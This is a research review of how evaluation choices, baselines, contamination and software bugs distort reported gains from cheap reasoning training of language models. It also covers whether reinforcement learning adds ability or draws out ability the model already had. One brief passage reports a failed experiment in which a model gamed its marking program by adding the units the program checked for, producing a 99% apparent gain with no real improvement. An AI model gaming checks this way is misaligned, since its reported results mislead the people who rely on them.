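The ten runs come from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, in which Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues examined how much test results depend on the way a model is run. They gave nine models the AIME 2024, AMC23 and MATH-500 tests, using 20 random seeds for each. A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator, so a new seed changes which tokens the program picks. The researchers then varied the settings, hardware and test software.

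| What they changed | Largest effect on a model's score |
|---|---|
| Random seed | 15 points |
| Temperature, which controls how often the program picks less likely tokens | 15 points |
| Top-p, which excludes the least likely tokens | 8 points |
| Computer cluster | 8 points |
| Test software | 4.5 points |

They describe the variation between seeds as a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points, but the standard deviations in their main results are mostly 3 to 8 points on the AIME. The highest figures in the first range are probably gaps between the best and worst runs.

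Hardware has the most surprising effect. One Open-RS model's score on AIME 2024 varied by 8 points across five clusters, even though the team averaged over several seeds. Processors can round numbers slightly differently, which occasionally changes one token and can then change everything the model writes afterwards. The evidence for the software effect is a 7-billion-parameter model that scored 22.2% with one test program and 17.7% with another, though some of that gap may be chance because each program was run only three times. DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 26.6% with both programs.

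Hochlehnert and colleagues then re-tested published models on one type of rented machine. They used the best settings they found for each model. They averaged the scores over ten runs on AIME and AMC23, and over three runs on MATH-500. All the models below started from DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, and most could write up to 32,768 tokens per answer.

| Model | AIME 2024, as first reported | AIME 2024, re-tested | AIME 2025 | AMC23 | MATH-500 |
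|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.9 | 28.7 | 22.3 | 71.5 | 84.9 |
| Open-RS1 | 30.0 | 28.9 | 21.3 | 75.0 | 85.1 |
| Open-RS2 | 30.0 | 31.3 | 22.7 | 73.0 | 84.1 |
| Open-RS3 | 46.7 | 29.7 | 24.7 | 69.2 | 84.2 |
| STILL-3 | – | 34.7 | 24.0 | 72.5 | 86.6 |
| FastCuRL | – | 36.3 | 27.0 | 78.8 | 87.9 |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1 | 37.0 | 30.3 | 76.2 | 87.8 |

When re-tested, none of the Open-RS models was reliably better than the model it started from. Open-RS3's gain on AIME 2024 shrank from 18 points to 1, with a standard error of about 2. On AMC23, the reported gain of 17 points shrank to 1.5, because the well-known 80% score fell to 73.0% and the starting model scored 71.5% instead of the 62.9% Dang and Ngo had found.

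DeepScaleR's gains held up. It beat the starting model by 8.3 points on AIME 2024 and 8.0 on AIME 2025, each more than three times the standard error. Hochlehnert and colleagues call it the only one of these models with robust improvements across the tests. That seems to slightly understate the results for FastCuRL, which gained 7.6 points on AIME 2024 and 4.7 on AIME 2025, with standard errors of about 2. They also point out that all the new models' AIME 2024 averages fall within the range of the starting model's individual runs. This comparison is too strict, because an average of ten runs varies much less than a single run.

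DeepScaleR, however, cost about $4,500 to train, more than a hundred times as much as Open-RS, according to *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026). The same paper lists the cost of STILL-3, whose gains were less certain, as $2,268. The re-tests show that reinforcement learning can improve a distilled model of this size, but they give no evidence that the $42 spent on Open-RS is enough.

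Reinforcement learning worked better on models that had not been distilled from a reasoning model. In the re-tests, a project called Oat-Zero raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3% to 79.4%. But Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of the model scored 82.9%, and Oat-Zero barely changed the AIME 2025 score (8.7% to 8.8%). Open-Reasoner-Zero, which started from the general Qwen2.5-7B model, did better, with 83.9% on MATH-500 and 15.7% on AIME 2025, where Qwen2.5-7B had solved nothing before the training. It also beat Alibaba's instruction-tuned version on five of six tests. Akgül and colleagues estimate that Open-Reasoner-Zero's training run cost $6,300.

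Gains from training on a stronger model's traces held up best. The 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1, a successor to s1 trained on traces from R1, scored 21.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.3% for its starting model, a gain nearly seven times its standard error. On MATH-500, s1.1 gained 3.7 points. OpenThinker, a similar model, scored 26.0% on AIME 2025 and 88.3% on MATH-500. The re-tests support cheap distillation more strongly than cheap reinforcement learning, but they did not include the 32-billion-parameter models for which s1 and LIMO reported their best-known scores.

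### One model, scored at 43.6% and at 84.9%

DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 84.9% on MATH-500 in the re-tests. DeepSeek, Dang and Ngo, and Wang and colleagues all measured between 82% and 84%, but Akgül and colleagues report 43.6% for the same model on the same 500 questions. They generated only one answer per question, which on a test of this size causes an error of about 2 points, too little to explain the 41-point gap.

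The most likely cause is a limit on answer length. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) gives the average number of tokens the model writes on each test when the limit is generous. The more it normally writes on a test, the more of its score it lost in the measurements by Akgül and colleagues.

| Test | Average answer, tokens | Score in *A Sober Look* | Score in *Rethinking RL* | Share of the score kept |
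|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 5,399 | 84.9 | 43.6 | 51% |
| AMC23 | 9,351 | 71.5 | 26.6 | 37% |
| AIME 2024 | 16,531 | 28.7 | 9.2 | 32% |

A limit on answer length can strongly affect this model's score. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* reports an experiment in which the model scored 0% on a mathematics test when the program cut its answers off at 512 tokens, 3.6% at 1,024, 16.9% at about 2,000 and 32.5% at about 4,000. An answer cut off early usually contains no result to mark.

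Akgül and colleagues do not report the limit they used in testing, so this explanation is an inference. Their prompt may also have contributed by asking the model for "a concise solution", which could have led it to skip some of the checking.

Akgül and colleagues use this low starting score to judge their own very cheap method, ReasonMaxxer, which trains a LoRA adapter on a model's own correct and incorrect attempts at 50 problems. For about $4, it raised the distilled model's MATH-500 score from 43.6% to 66.2%. But the same model scores 84.9% without this training when it has enough room to finish its answers. The training may mostly have taught the model to reach an answer sooner, which would be useful to someone who needs short answers but wouldn't show that the model can solve harder problems. The same test gave DeepScaleR 50.2%, compared with 87.8% in the re-tests, so it also made the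 $4 method look better than a $4,500 one.

### Starting scores that were too low

Models that have only been pretrained are also sensitive to test settings. Published MATH-500 scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the starting point for PocketRL and many other projects, differ by more than 30 points.

| Who tested the model | Method | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Chung and Du | Tokens picked at random, at temperature 1 | 30.2 |
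| Akgül and colleagues | One answer per question, with a plain prompt | 37.4 |
| Chung and Du | Most likely token every time | 50.0 |
| Hochlehnert and colleagues | Best settings found for the model | 64.3 |

Random picking hurts this model because an answer is a long series of choices, and one bad choice can ruin it. If one token in a thousand is a ruinous choice, an answer of 1,100 tokens, the average for PocketRL's base model, has only a one-in-three chance of avoiding them all. Reinforcement learning makes these bad choices rarer, but a user can get much of the same benefit for free by lowering the temperature.

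PocketRL's trained model scored 79.9% on MATH-500. That is 50 points above the lowest starting score in the table and 16 above the highest.

In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations* (2025), Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for this problem. They compared each paper's starting scores with Alibaba's published figures and with those in *A Sober Look*, which Prabhu also co-wrote. In most of the papers, the starting scores were much too low. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model does when properly tested.

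One of the seven, *Spurious Rewards*, reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improves even when the rewards are unrelated to whether its answers are right. It measured gains from a starting score of about 49% on MATH-500. The table shows three of those gains recalculated from a starting score of 64.3%.

| Reward used in training | Reported gain | Approximate final score | Gain over 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
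| Correct answers | 28.8 | 78 | 14 |
| Random | 21.4 | 70 | 6 |
| Correct format only | 16.4 | 65 | 1 |

One reasonable objection to this calculation is that the final scores come from one test set-up and the new starting score from another. If better settings also raised the trained model's score by 15 points, the original gains would stand. Testing both models in the same set-up would show whether they do, but Chandak and colleagues could not run that test because, as far as they knew, the teams had not released their trained weights.

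Three other models in *A Sober Look* provide an indirect check. Other teams trained them from Qwen2.5-Math-7B with correct rewards. When tested in the same way as the starting model, they gained between 12 and 15 points on MATH-500, close to the corrected figure of 14. So about half of the 28.8-point gain probably came from a poor measurement of the starting model. None of the three models was trained with random rewards, so they provide little evidence about the gains from those.

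The limit on answer length is a problem in these papers too. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), another of the seven, allowed most models 3,072 tokens per answer and DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model 8,192. The distilled model's answers to AIME problems average about twice its limit. Under such a limit, training that only shortens answers will look like an improvement in mathematics.

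### Test questions in the pretraining data

A model can also do well on a test because the questions were in its pretraining data, a problem known as contamination. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, checked for it by giving models only the first part of each question. One MATH-500 problem is to count the integers n greater than 1 for which 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power. The general Qwen2.5-7B model received only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", wrote the rest of the question word for word, and then gave the correct answer, 7.

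The next table shows how often two models completed a question exactly after seeing its first 60%.

| Test | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva | 272 | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 100 | 0% | 0% |

The Qwen model also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the shortened MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.4% for Llama. That is hard to explain without memorisation, since a reader who sees 60% of a problem usually can't tell what the question is. The model completed no questions from the two tests that appeared after Alibaba released Qwen2.5, AIME 2025 and this version of LiveMathBench. It also completed hardly any from Minerva, which dates from 2022, so an older test isn't necessarily contaminated.

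This affects most of the low-cost results. PocketRL's 7-billion-parameter run started from the model in the table, and the distilled model behind Open-RS and Tina derives from a smaller model in the same family. Wu and colleagues did not test that smaller model or the 32-billion-parameter one used for s1, so the extent of contamination in those two models is uncertain.

If a model has memorised some of a test's answers, its scores before and after training both overstate its ability. The gain is also misleading if training makes the model better at recalling those answers. To avoid this problem, Wu and colleagues tested reinforcement learning on newly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily on them when the rewards were correct, but did not improve reliably when the rewards were random. Reinforcement learning with correct rewards has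 a real effect, but MATH-500 is a poor measure of it in these models.

Contamination may also explain a pattern in *A Sober Look*. Oat-Zero improved by 7.3 points on AIME 2024 but by only 0.1 on AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues attribute such differences to overfitting, in which reinforcement learning fits a model too closely to familiar kinds of problem. But Oat-Zero's base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scored 12 points higher on AIME 2024 than on AIME 2025 before that training. It had probably seen some of the 2024 questions, and the 2025 exam may also have been harder.

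For models based on Qwen2.5, AIME 2025 questions are less likely than AIME 2024 questions to have been in the pretraining data, though the test is just as small. The risk is higher for newer base models, such as the Qwen3.8 model in PocketRL's larger run, because their developers may have collected pretraining data after the 2025 questions appeared online.

### Bugs that weakened the simpler method

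Some misleading comparisons come from errors in training software. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) found two such errors while checking a series of papers on "mixed-policy" methods, which combine a teacher's examples with reinforcement learning in one stage. Those papers had reported better results than the usual approach of supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

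The more serious bug entered DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, in September 2024. When a batch of examples is too large for a GPU's memory, the program splits it into smaller pieces, adds up their gradients and updates the weights once. DeepSpeed can also save GPU memory by keeping the optimizer's data in the computer's main memory. When a team used both features together, only the gradients from the first piece reached the optimizer. With a batch split into eight pieces, the model would learn from one-eighth of the examples, although the GPUs had processed them all. The bug was easy to miss because training still ran and the model improved.

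The second bug was in how some programs averaged the training error. They calculated an average for each piece of a batch and then averaged those averages. If one piece contains 1,000 tokens of solutions and another 9,000, each token in the first counts nine times as much as each token in the second. This causes no harm in pretraining, where developers pack text into pieces of equal length, but worked solutions vary widely in length.

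Limozin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 46,000 of R1's solutions with and without the bugs. The scores are averages over six tests and three training runs.

| Training software | Average score |
|---|---|
| Both bugs present | 48.3 |
| Averaging bug fixed | 49.1 |
| Optimizer bug fixed | 53.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 |
| A separate program without either bug | 53.8 |

The optimizer bug distorted the comparisons because it affected only the fine-tuned models, which were trained with the faulty programs. The mixed-policy methods ran in different software that did not use DeepSpeed. After the corrections, fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning averaged 57.0% on six mathematics tests, compared with 53.2% for the best reported mixed-policy result. With a Llama model of 8 billion parameters, the scores were 43.7% and 21.5%, respectively.

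Ordinary training settings mattered as much as the bugs. One of the mixed-policy teams had used a learning rate ten times lower for its fine-tuned comparison model. When Limozin and colleagues used two other teams' settings instead, the comparison model's average score rose from 48.3% to 53.8%, and the new method's advantage shrank from 7.6 points to 2.1.

Their own comparison also has a weakness, because they re-ran only two of the five mixed-policy methods, once each, and took the other scores from the original papers. LUFFY, one of the two, averaged 46.3% in their run and 50.1% in its developers' report. Still, their corrected models also beat the higher reported scores on the mathematics tests.

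These results are mostly encouraging for low-budget training. Teams with few GPUs are especially likely to move the optimizer's data into main memory, so this bug may have led some of them to underestimate supervised fine-tuning. DeepSpeed's developers have accepted the fix. The standard two-stage method also outperformed the mixed-policy methods on mathematics even when its reinforcement learning was cut from 500 updates to 50.

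### How many training runs a small gain needs

The seeds in *A Sober Look* change only how a finished model answers the test, but training is random too. A new training seed changes the order of the examples and the starting values of an adapter, and in reinforcement learning it also changes the answers the model learns from. Two runs of the same recipe therefore produce different models, and a team that trains only once cannot tell how much of its result was due to chance.

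Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and spent several weeks building new datasets to raise accuracy. Late in the project, they trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed. The models scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on the same 1,000 questions. This 7.7-point range was larger than any effect they had measured from changing the data or the training recipe.

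To detect a true difference Δ between two recipes with 90% probability, they calculate that each recipe needs about

> n = 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ)²

training runs, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. Their σ was 4.4 points. A gain of 6.3 points, the largest they had seen, would need 11 runs of each recipe, and a gain of 3.2 points would need 40. Small tests add to the problem. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about training on one or a few GPUs, describes a ranking based on 36 test questions that changed when Verma increased the number to 500.

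Training noise is sometimes smaller. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for programming, includes three runs for each of several settings. The standard deviation across runs was at most 0.5 points for a 32-billion-parameter model and 0.7 to 1.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter one. With a standard deviation of 1 point, the formula gives three runs as the number needed to detect a 3-point gain.

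The Greek result may be unusual because one of the three runs partly failed. In that run, 41% of answers lacked the final line the prompt asked for, compared with 3% and 10% in the others, and the score on logic questions fell sharply. An estimate of σ from three runs is also very rough. But a team can't know whether its recipe is stable until it has repeated the run. The cheapest projects can afford to do this, since eleven repeats of PocketRL's $4.71 run would cost $52, less than many teams have spent on a single run.

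### What a credible low-cost claim should report

The problems above suggest a fairly short list of requirements. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend several of them, including at least ten test runs on small tests, and Chandak and colleagues ask for the release of weights and individual answers. A team that claims a large gain for a few dollars should report:

- the untrained model's score with the prompt and settings that suit it best, and with enough room to finish its answers
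- averages over repeated test runs, with their spread
- results from several training runs
- a score on at least one test that is newer than the base model
- how it chose the published version, which should not depend on the test scores
- the trained weights, the code and the model's individual answers

It also helps to state in advance which differences are too small to count. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) draws no conclusions from differences below about 3 points. The marking program needs checking too. In a failed experiment described in the same paper, the model learned to add the units that the program checked for, which produced an apparent gain of 99% without any real improvement.

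The next table compares three papers from 2026. The work by Limozin and colleagues is an example of more careful testing, though it is not a few-dollar project.

| Practice | Chung and Du (PocketRL, 7B) | Akgül and colleagues (ReasonMaxxer) | Limozin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs per result | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Answers per AIME question | 8 | 8 | 32 |
| Limit on answer length | 3,000 tokens | Not reported | 8,192 tokens |
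| Includes AIME 2025 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Competing models tested in the same set-up | All six | All | Two of five |
| Model families other than Qwen | None | Mistral | Llama |

Of the few-dollar results, PocketRL comes closest to meeting the requirements. Chung and Du report the model from the last update, so they did not pick a version that scored well by luck, as the Tina team may have done. They also published their code and tested the six competing models themselves, giving each the prompt it was trained with. Their average over six tests has a standard error of only 0.2 points across the three training runs. The work appeared on 27 November 2026, so outside researchers have had little time to repeat it.

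These checks are good evidence that PocketRL matches similar models at a much lower price, because all the models took the same tests under the same conditions. The size of its gain over the untrained model is less certain. On AIME 2025, the cleanest of the six tests for measuring that gain, Chung and Du found a rise from 2.5% to 12.5%. But Hochlehnert and colleagues, using better settings, measured 8.7% for the same untrained model, which would reduce the gain to about 4 points, or roughly one question. Oat-Zero scored 11.2% in PocketRL's tests but only 8.8% in Hochlehnert's. On new competition problems, the true benefit of a run like this could be very small.

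## Does cheap training add ability or bring out what the model already had?

Ye and colleagues concluded from LIMO that a few hundred examples can only draw out knowledge a model already has. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) works the same way. According to the elicitation hypothesis, the base model can already solve the problems, but unreliably, and training makes it use its successful approaches more often. The rival hypothesis is that training teaches the model new methods, which let it solve problems it couldn't solve before.

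If training only brings out ability the base model already had, the base model should solve the same problems when given enough attempts, and models that are weak at a subject should gain little. If training adds ability, the trained model should solve some problems that the base model can't solve in any practical number of attempts. The number has to be limited because a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so unlimited attempts would eventually produce almost any solution.

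Most of the evidence suggests that training runs costing a few dollars bring out abilities the model already had. The clearest signs of new ability come from much longer training or from training on a teacher model's reasoning traces.

### What repeated attempts reveal

The usual test compares the two models' pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

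> pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that is right 5% of the time solves the problem at least once in 64 attempts with a probability of 96%.

| Success rate per attempt | 64 attempts | 256 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1% | 47% | 92% | over 99% |
| 0.1% | 6% | 23% | 64% |

Training that raises a model's success rate on a problem from 5% to 60% greatly improves pass@1 but hardly changes pass@64, because the original model would almost always solve the problem at least once in 64 attempts. A large gain in pass@1 with no gain in pass@k at high k suggests that training brought out ability the model already had.

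Testers usually collect n answers to a problem, count the c correct ones, and work out how often a random selection of k answers would include a correct one:

> pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If 2 of 512 answers are correct, even by luck, the estimate of pass@256 is 75%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared RL-trained models of up to 32 billion parameters with their base models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models did better with one or a few attempts per problem, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them after tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its RL-trained version at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model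 solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

They also followed one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model through GRPO training. The table shows its percentage scores on 821 olympiad-level problems kept out of the training set, and on MATH-500.

| Updates | Olympiad problems, pass@1 | Olympiad problems, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
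|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 updates, and most of the loss in pass@256 came later. Yue and colleagues write that base models "consistently" overtake the trained ones, which is slightly too strong, because in their comparison of six RL algorithms, all six trained models had a marginally higher pass@256 on MATH-500 than the base model. Short runs like those of Open-RS seem to leave the range of problems a model can solve about the same.

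Part of the later loss probably occurs because training concentrates the model on fewer approaches. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's. This helped slightly, but the trained model still fell behind at high k.

Distillation gave a different result. DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model scored clearly higher than its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at every number of attempts tested. A teacher's traces can evidently give a student methods it lacked. However, DeepSeek trained it on 800,000 samples, so this comparison doesn't show whether s1's thousand examples would have the same effect.

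### Lucky guesses and easy problems

The pass@k test has a weakness on the AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of solving a given problem at least once in 1,024 attempts. Models with more varied wrong answers are also more likely to be right by luck, which favours base models.

To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues removed the 12 AIME problems that were easiest to guess and read the solutions to the hardest of the rest. The base model had solved seven of these, five with valid reasoning and one with reasoning that was unclear. The RL-trained model had solved six, four with valid reasoning. Programming offers a better check, because a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests. Of the roughly 50 programming problems for which the paper lists results, the starting model solved 23 and the RL-trained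 model solved 20, including only one that the starting model had not.

Even the hand-checked solutions can contain mistakes. In one that the paper prints as correct, the model gives two sums as 1,924 and 805 when they should be 2,024 and 905. It still reaches the right answer, 73, because both sums are 100 too low and the errors cancel when it subtracts one from the other. Its method was sound, so the example still suggests that the base model knew how to approach the problem.

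A second experiment, in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), isolated 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always picked the most likely token, but got right after RL. The untrained model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. It was right 23.5% of the time on a single attempt, so these problems were well within its reach. The result therefore provides little evidence about problems at the limit of a model's ability.

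### How few choices the training changes

To examine the effect of RL training, Akgül and colleagues had a base model answer the MATH-500 questions and compared its most likely next token at every position with that of its RL-trained version.

| Base model and algorithm | Positions where the top choice differed | New choice outside the base model's top five | Average rank of the new choice |
|---|---|---|---|
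| Qwen2.5 1.5B, GRPO | 2.11% | 0.02% | 2.30 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GRPO | 1.04% | 0.01% | 2.14 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, PPO | 4.08% | 0.12% | 2.39 |
| Qwen3 4B, GRPO | 2.31% | 0.02% | 2.25 |

Training changed the model's top choice at 1% to 4% of positions, and the new choice was usually the base model's second or third. Akgül and colleagues write that no new choice fell outside the base model's top five, but their table shows a few that did.

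The changes occurred mostly where the base model was uncertain. A standard measure of uncertainty at one position is the entropy

> H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

where the sum covers every token v in the vocabulary. H is zero when the model gives one token all the probability, and 0.69 when it splits the probability evenly between two. Entropy was 8 to 13 times higher at the changed positions than elsewhere.

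Akgül and colleagues then had the base model write answers while a program substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models disagreed. These answers were exactly as accurate as the trained model's, but that was almost guaranteed. Both models always picked their most likely token, so replacing every differing token produces essentially the text the trained model would have written.

In one variant of the experiment, substituting random tokens from the base model's top 20 gave no improvement, so the choice of token matters. In another, the program used the trained model's token only where the base model's entropy was above a threshold. This affected 1.2% to 8.3% of tokens, matched the trained model's performance for one pair of models, and recovered much of the gain for the others. The base model's uncertainty therefore shows roughly where training makes a difference.

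In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the substitution test without the built-in match. Their base model, Qwen3-4B, picked tokens partly at random except where the two models' top choices differed. They compared this method with simpler changes on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025.

| What they did to the base model | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
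| Nothing | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| Forced every answer to begin with "Alright" | 13.2 | 35.0 |
| Same opening, and the base model's own top token at disagreements | 14.7 | 36.7 |
| Forced "Wait" at set places | 4.5 | 20.8 |
| Used the trained model's token at disagreements | 18.4 | 43.3 |
| For comparison, the RL-trained model | 19.3 | 40.0 |

Replacing about 4% of the base model's tokens with the trained model's recovered 90% of the gain in pass@1 from training. Starting answers with "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered 35%. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule made the base model much worse, although the trained model uses the word often. In a sample of successful answers, about three-quarters of the substitutions were ordinary changes of wording, and only a small share were reflective words such as "Wait".

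Changing 4% of tokens can still have a large effect, because everything written after a changed token depends on it. With the substitutions, answers grew from an average of 3,248 tokens to 6,217, nearly as long as the trained model's. The small percentages show that the base model already had the right token among its top options, but not that finding the right one was easy.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the base model could find the right choices by itself. They used power sampling, which favours whole answers to which the model already gives high probability. In their version, an answer twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. This recovered 18% to 27% of the RL gain on MATH-500 across three models, but gave no consistent improvement on the AIME. The sampling method is approximate and left more answers unfinished, so the test may understate what the base model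 can do. Still, the rewards seem to supply information missing from the base model's probabilities about which of several plausible continuations tends to lead to a correct answer.

The same experiment also makes pass@k harder to interpret. After 256 attempts, the base model had solved 61.6% of the problems and the RL-trained model 61.4%, the same pattern that Yue and colleagues had found. The base model with substitutions solved 67.5%. Its lead over the trained model has a 95% interval of 0.8 to 11 points, but its lead over the base model alone could be due to chance. RL had apparently taught the trained model useful choices that did not raise its own pass@256, probably because its answers had become less varied. Zhang and colleagues caution that this does not prove that new reasoning paths exist.

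### ReasonMaxxer: similar gains from 50 problems

If RLVR mostly changes a few choices among tokens that the base model already favours, a simpler method might achieve the same result. Akgül and colleagues built ReasonMaxxer to test this:

1. The base model writes 20 answers to each of 150 problems. The method keeps 50 problems with both right and wrong answers, which gives 1,000 answers.
2. A program calculates the entropy at each token and marks the most uncertain few percent as decision points.
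3. At those points, training makes the tokens from correct answers more likely and those from wrong answers less likely.
4. Everywhere else, a penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

Steps 3 and 4 reduce the loss

> L = −Σ Aᵢ log p(xₜ) + 0.2 × D

The sum covers the decision points, xₜ is the token the model wrote there, and D measures how much the model has changed at all other positions. Aᵢ is the advantage of answer i, calculated almost exactly as in GRPO. Training updates only a LoRA adapter, and the model writes its answers once, before training, instead of after every update.

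The table compares ReasonMaxxer with the best-scoring RL-trained model that Akgül and colleagues tested for each base model. Scores are averages over six mathematics tests. The table leaves out DeepSeek's distilled model, whose starting score in these tests was far too low.

| Base model | Untrained | RL-trained | Cost of RL | ReasonMaxxer | Cost of ReasonMaxxer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 18.2 | 28.7 | $200 | 28.2 | $4 |
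| Qwen2.5 7B | 35.1 | 48.5 | $6,300 | 47.2 | $5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 22.9 | 46.1 | $600 | 46.3 | $5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 35.3 | 43.6 | $103,000 | 44.0 | $25 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 18.9 | 20.0 | $100 | 27.8 | $4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 28.2 | 40.6 | $4,600 | 47.6 | $4 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.6 | 5.5 | $600 | 8.9 | $8 |

ReasonMaxxer's cost figures are more complete than most because they include generating the answers, trying four entropy thresholds and choosing the final version. Many of the RL costs are estimates based on published training scripts.

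On Qwen2.5 7B, ReasonMaxxer lost on five of the six tests to Open-Reasoner-Zero, an RL-trained model that cost $6,300. On Qwen3 4B, the AMC23 and AIME comparisons look unreliable. The RL-trained model scored 74.6% on MATH-500, compared with 66.0% for ReasonMaxxer, but only 5.0% on AMC23, where even the untrained model scored 21.6%. A model that good at MATH-500 should not fail almost every AMC problem, so something probably went wrong in the testing. Its AIME score was also implausibly low. Without those two tests, the RL-trained model averages about 59% and ReasonMaxxer about 57%.

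The comparison between $25 and $103,000 has a similar problem. In these tests, the 32-billion-parameter Open-Reasoner-Zero scored 64.6% on MATH-500, while the 7-billion-parameter version scored 73.2%. The settings probably lowered the larger model's score. ReasonMaxxer's results on the smaller Qwen2.5 models are more convincing.

Akgül and colleagues describe ReasonMaxxer as free of reinforcement learning. It avoids the repeated loop of writing answers and updating the model, but it still rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones with nearly the same formula as GRPO. It is perhaps best described as a single round of reinforcement learning on stored answers. Training Qwen2.5 1.5B only on correct answers, without the penalties, raised its MATH-500 score from 29.8% to 39.8%, while the full method raised it to 50.2%. The experiment suggests that much of the computing in long reinforcement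 learning runs adds little on these tests. This supports the view that training brings out ability the model already had, but it doesn't settle whether longer runs can do more on harder problems.

### Training on one problem or with random rewards

Two stranger results support the same conclusion. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* reported large gains from repeated training on a single problem. *Spurious Rewards* reported gains even with random rewards. One problem cannot teach a model algebra, geometry and number theory, and random rewards contain no information about which answers are right. Both papers understated their starting scores, but any gains left after correcting for that must come mostly from what the model already knew.

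In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several models on different kinds of task to see when such effects occur. They found that the outcome depends mainly on whether the base model is already good at the task, as measured by pass@k. If it is, training can work surprisingly well with only one example, with inaccurate rewards, or with only wrong answers, which teach the model what to avoid. These shortcuts taught the model little on tasks where it was weak, but standard RL with accurate rewards still worked.

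The last finding is hard to reconcile with the strictest form of elicitation, in which training can only reveal existing skill. If that were true, accurate rewards, like random ones, should have had little effect on the harder tasks. But a weak model may still succeed occasionally, and accurate rewards can build on those successes in a way that random rewards cannot. The one-example results mainly show how much untapped mathematical ability some Qwen models had, and they are a poor guide to training in other subjects.

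### When training goes beyond the base model

Standard RLVR has trouble adding ability because a model learns nothing from a problem when all its answers are wrong. It therefore learns least from the problems it would most likely have to use a new method to solve.

Wachi, Kinoshita and colleagues (2026), in *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, express this in terms of answer length. They define the relative budget of a problem as

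> ξ = H / E[T]

Here H is the maximum number of tokens allowed per answer (not the entropy), and E[T] is the average number the base model needs to reach a correct solution. When ξ is close to zero, correct answers are too rare to learn from, and when it is very large, the model usually succeeds and has little left to learn. In the paper's experiments, learning was most efficient when ξ was between 1.5 and 2, meaning the limit was 1.5 to 2 times the average number of tokens the model needs. The theory leaves out problems the base model cannot solve at all, so it explains how fast training can improve existing skills but doesn't address whether training can add new ones.

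A little help from a teacher can get around this difficulty. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, first gave a model 256 attempts at each problem to find those at or just beyond the limit of its ability. A teacher then wrote traces for 20 of them. The team fine-tuned the model on these traces, applied GRPO and repeated the whole process twice. Across five models, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points.

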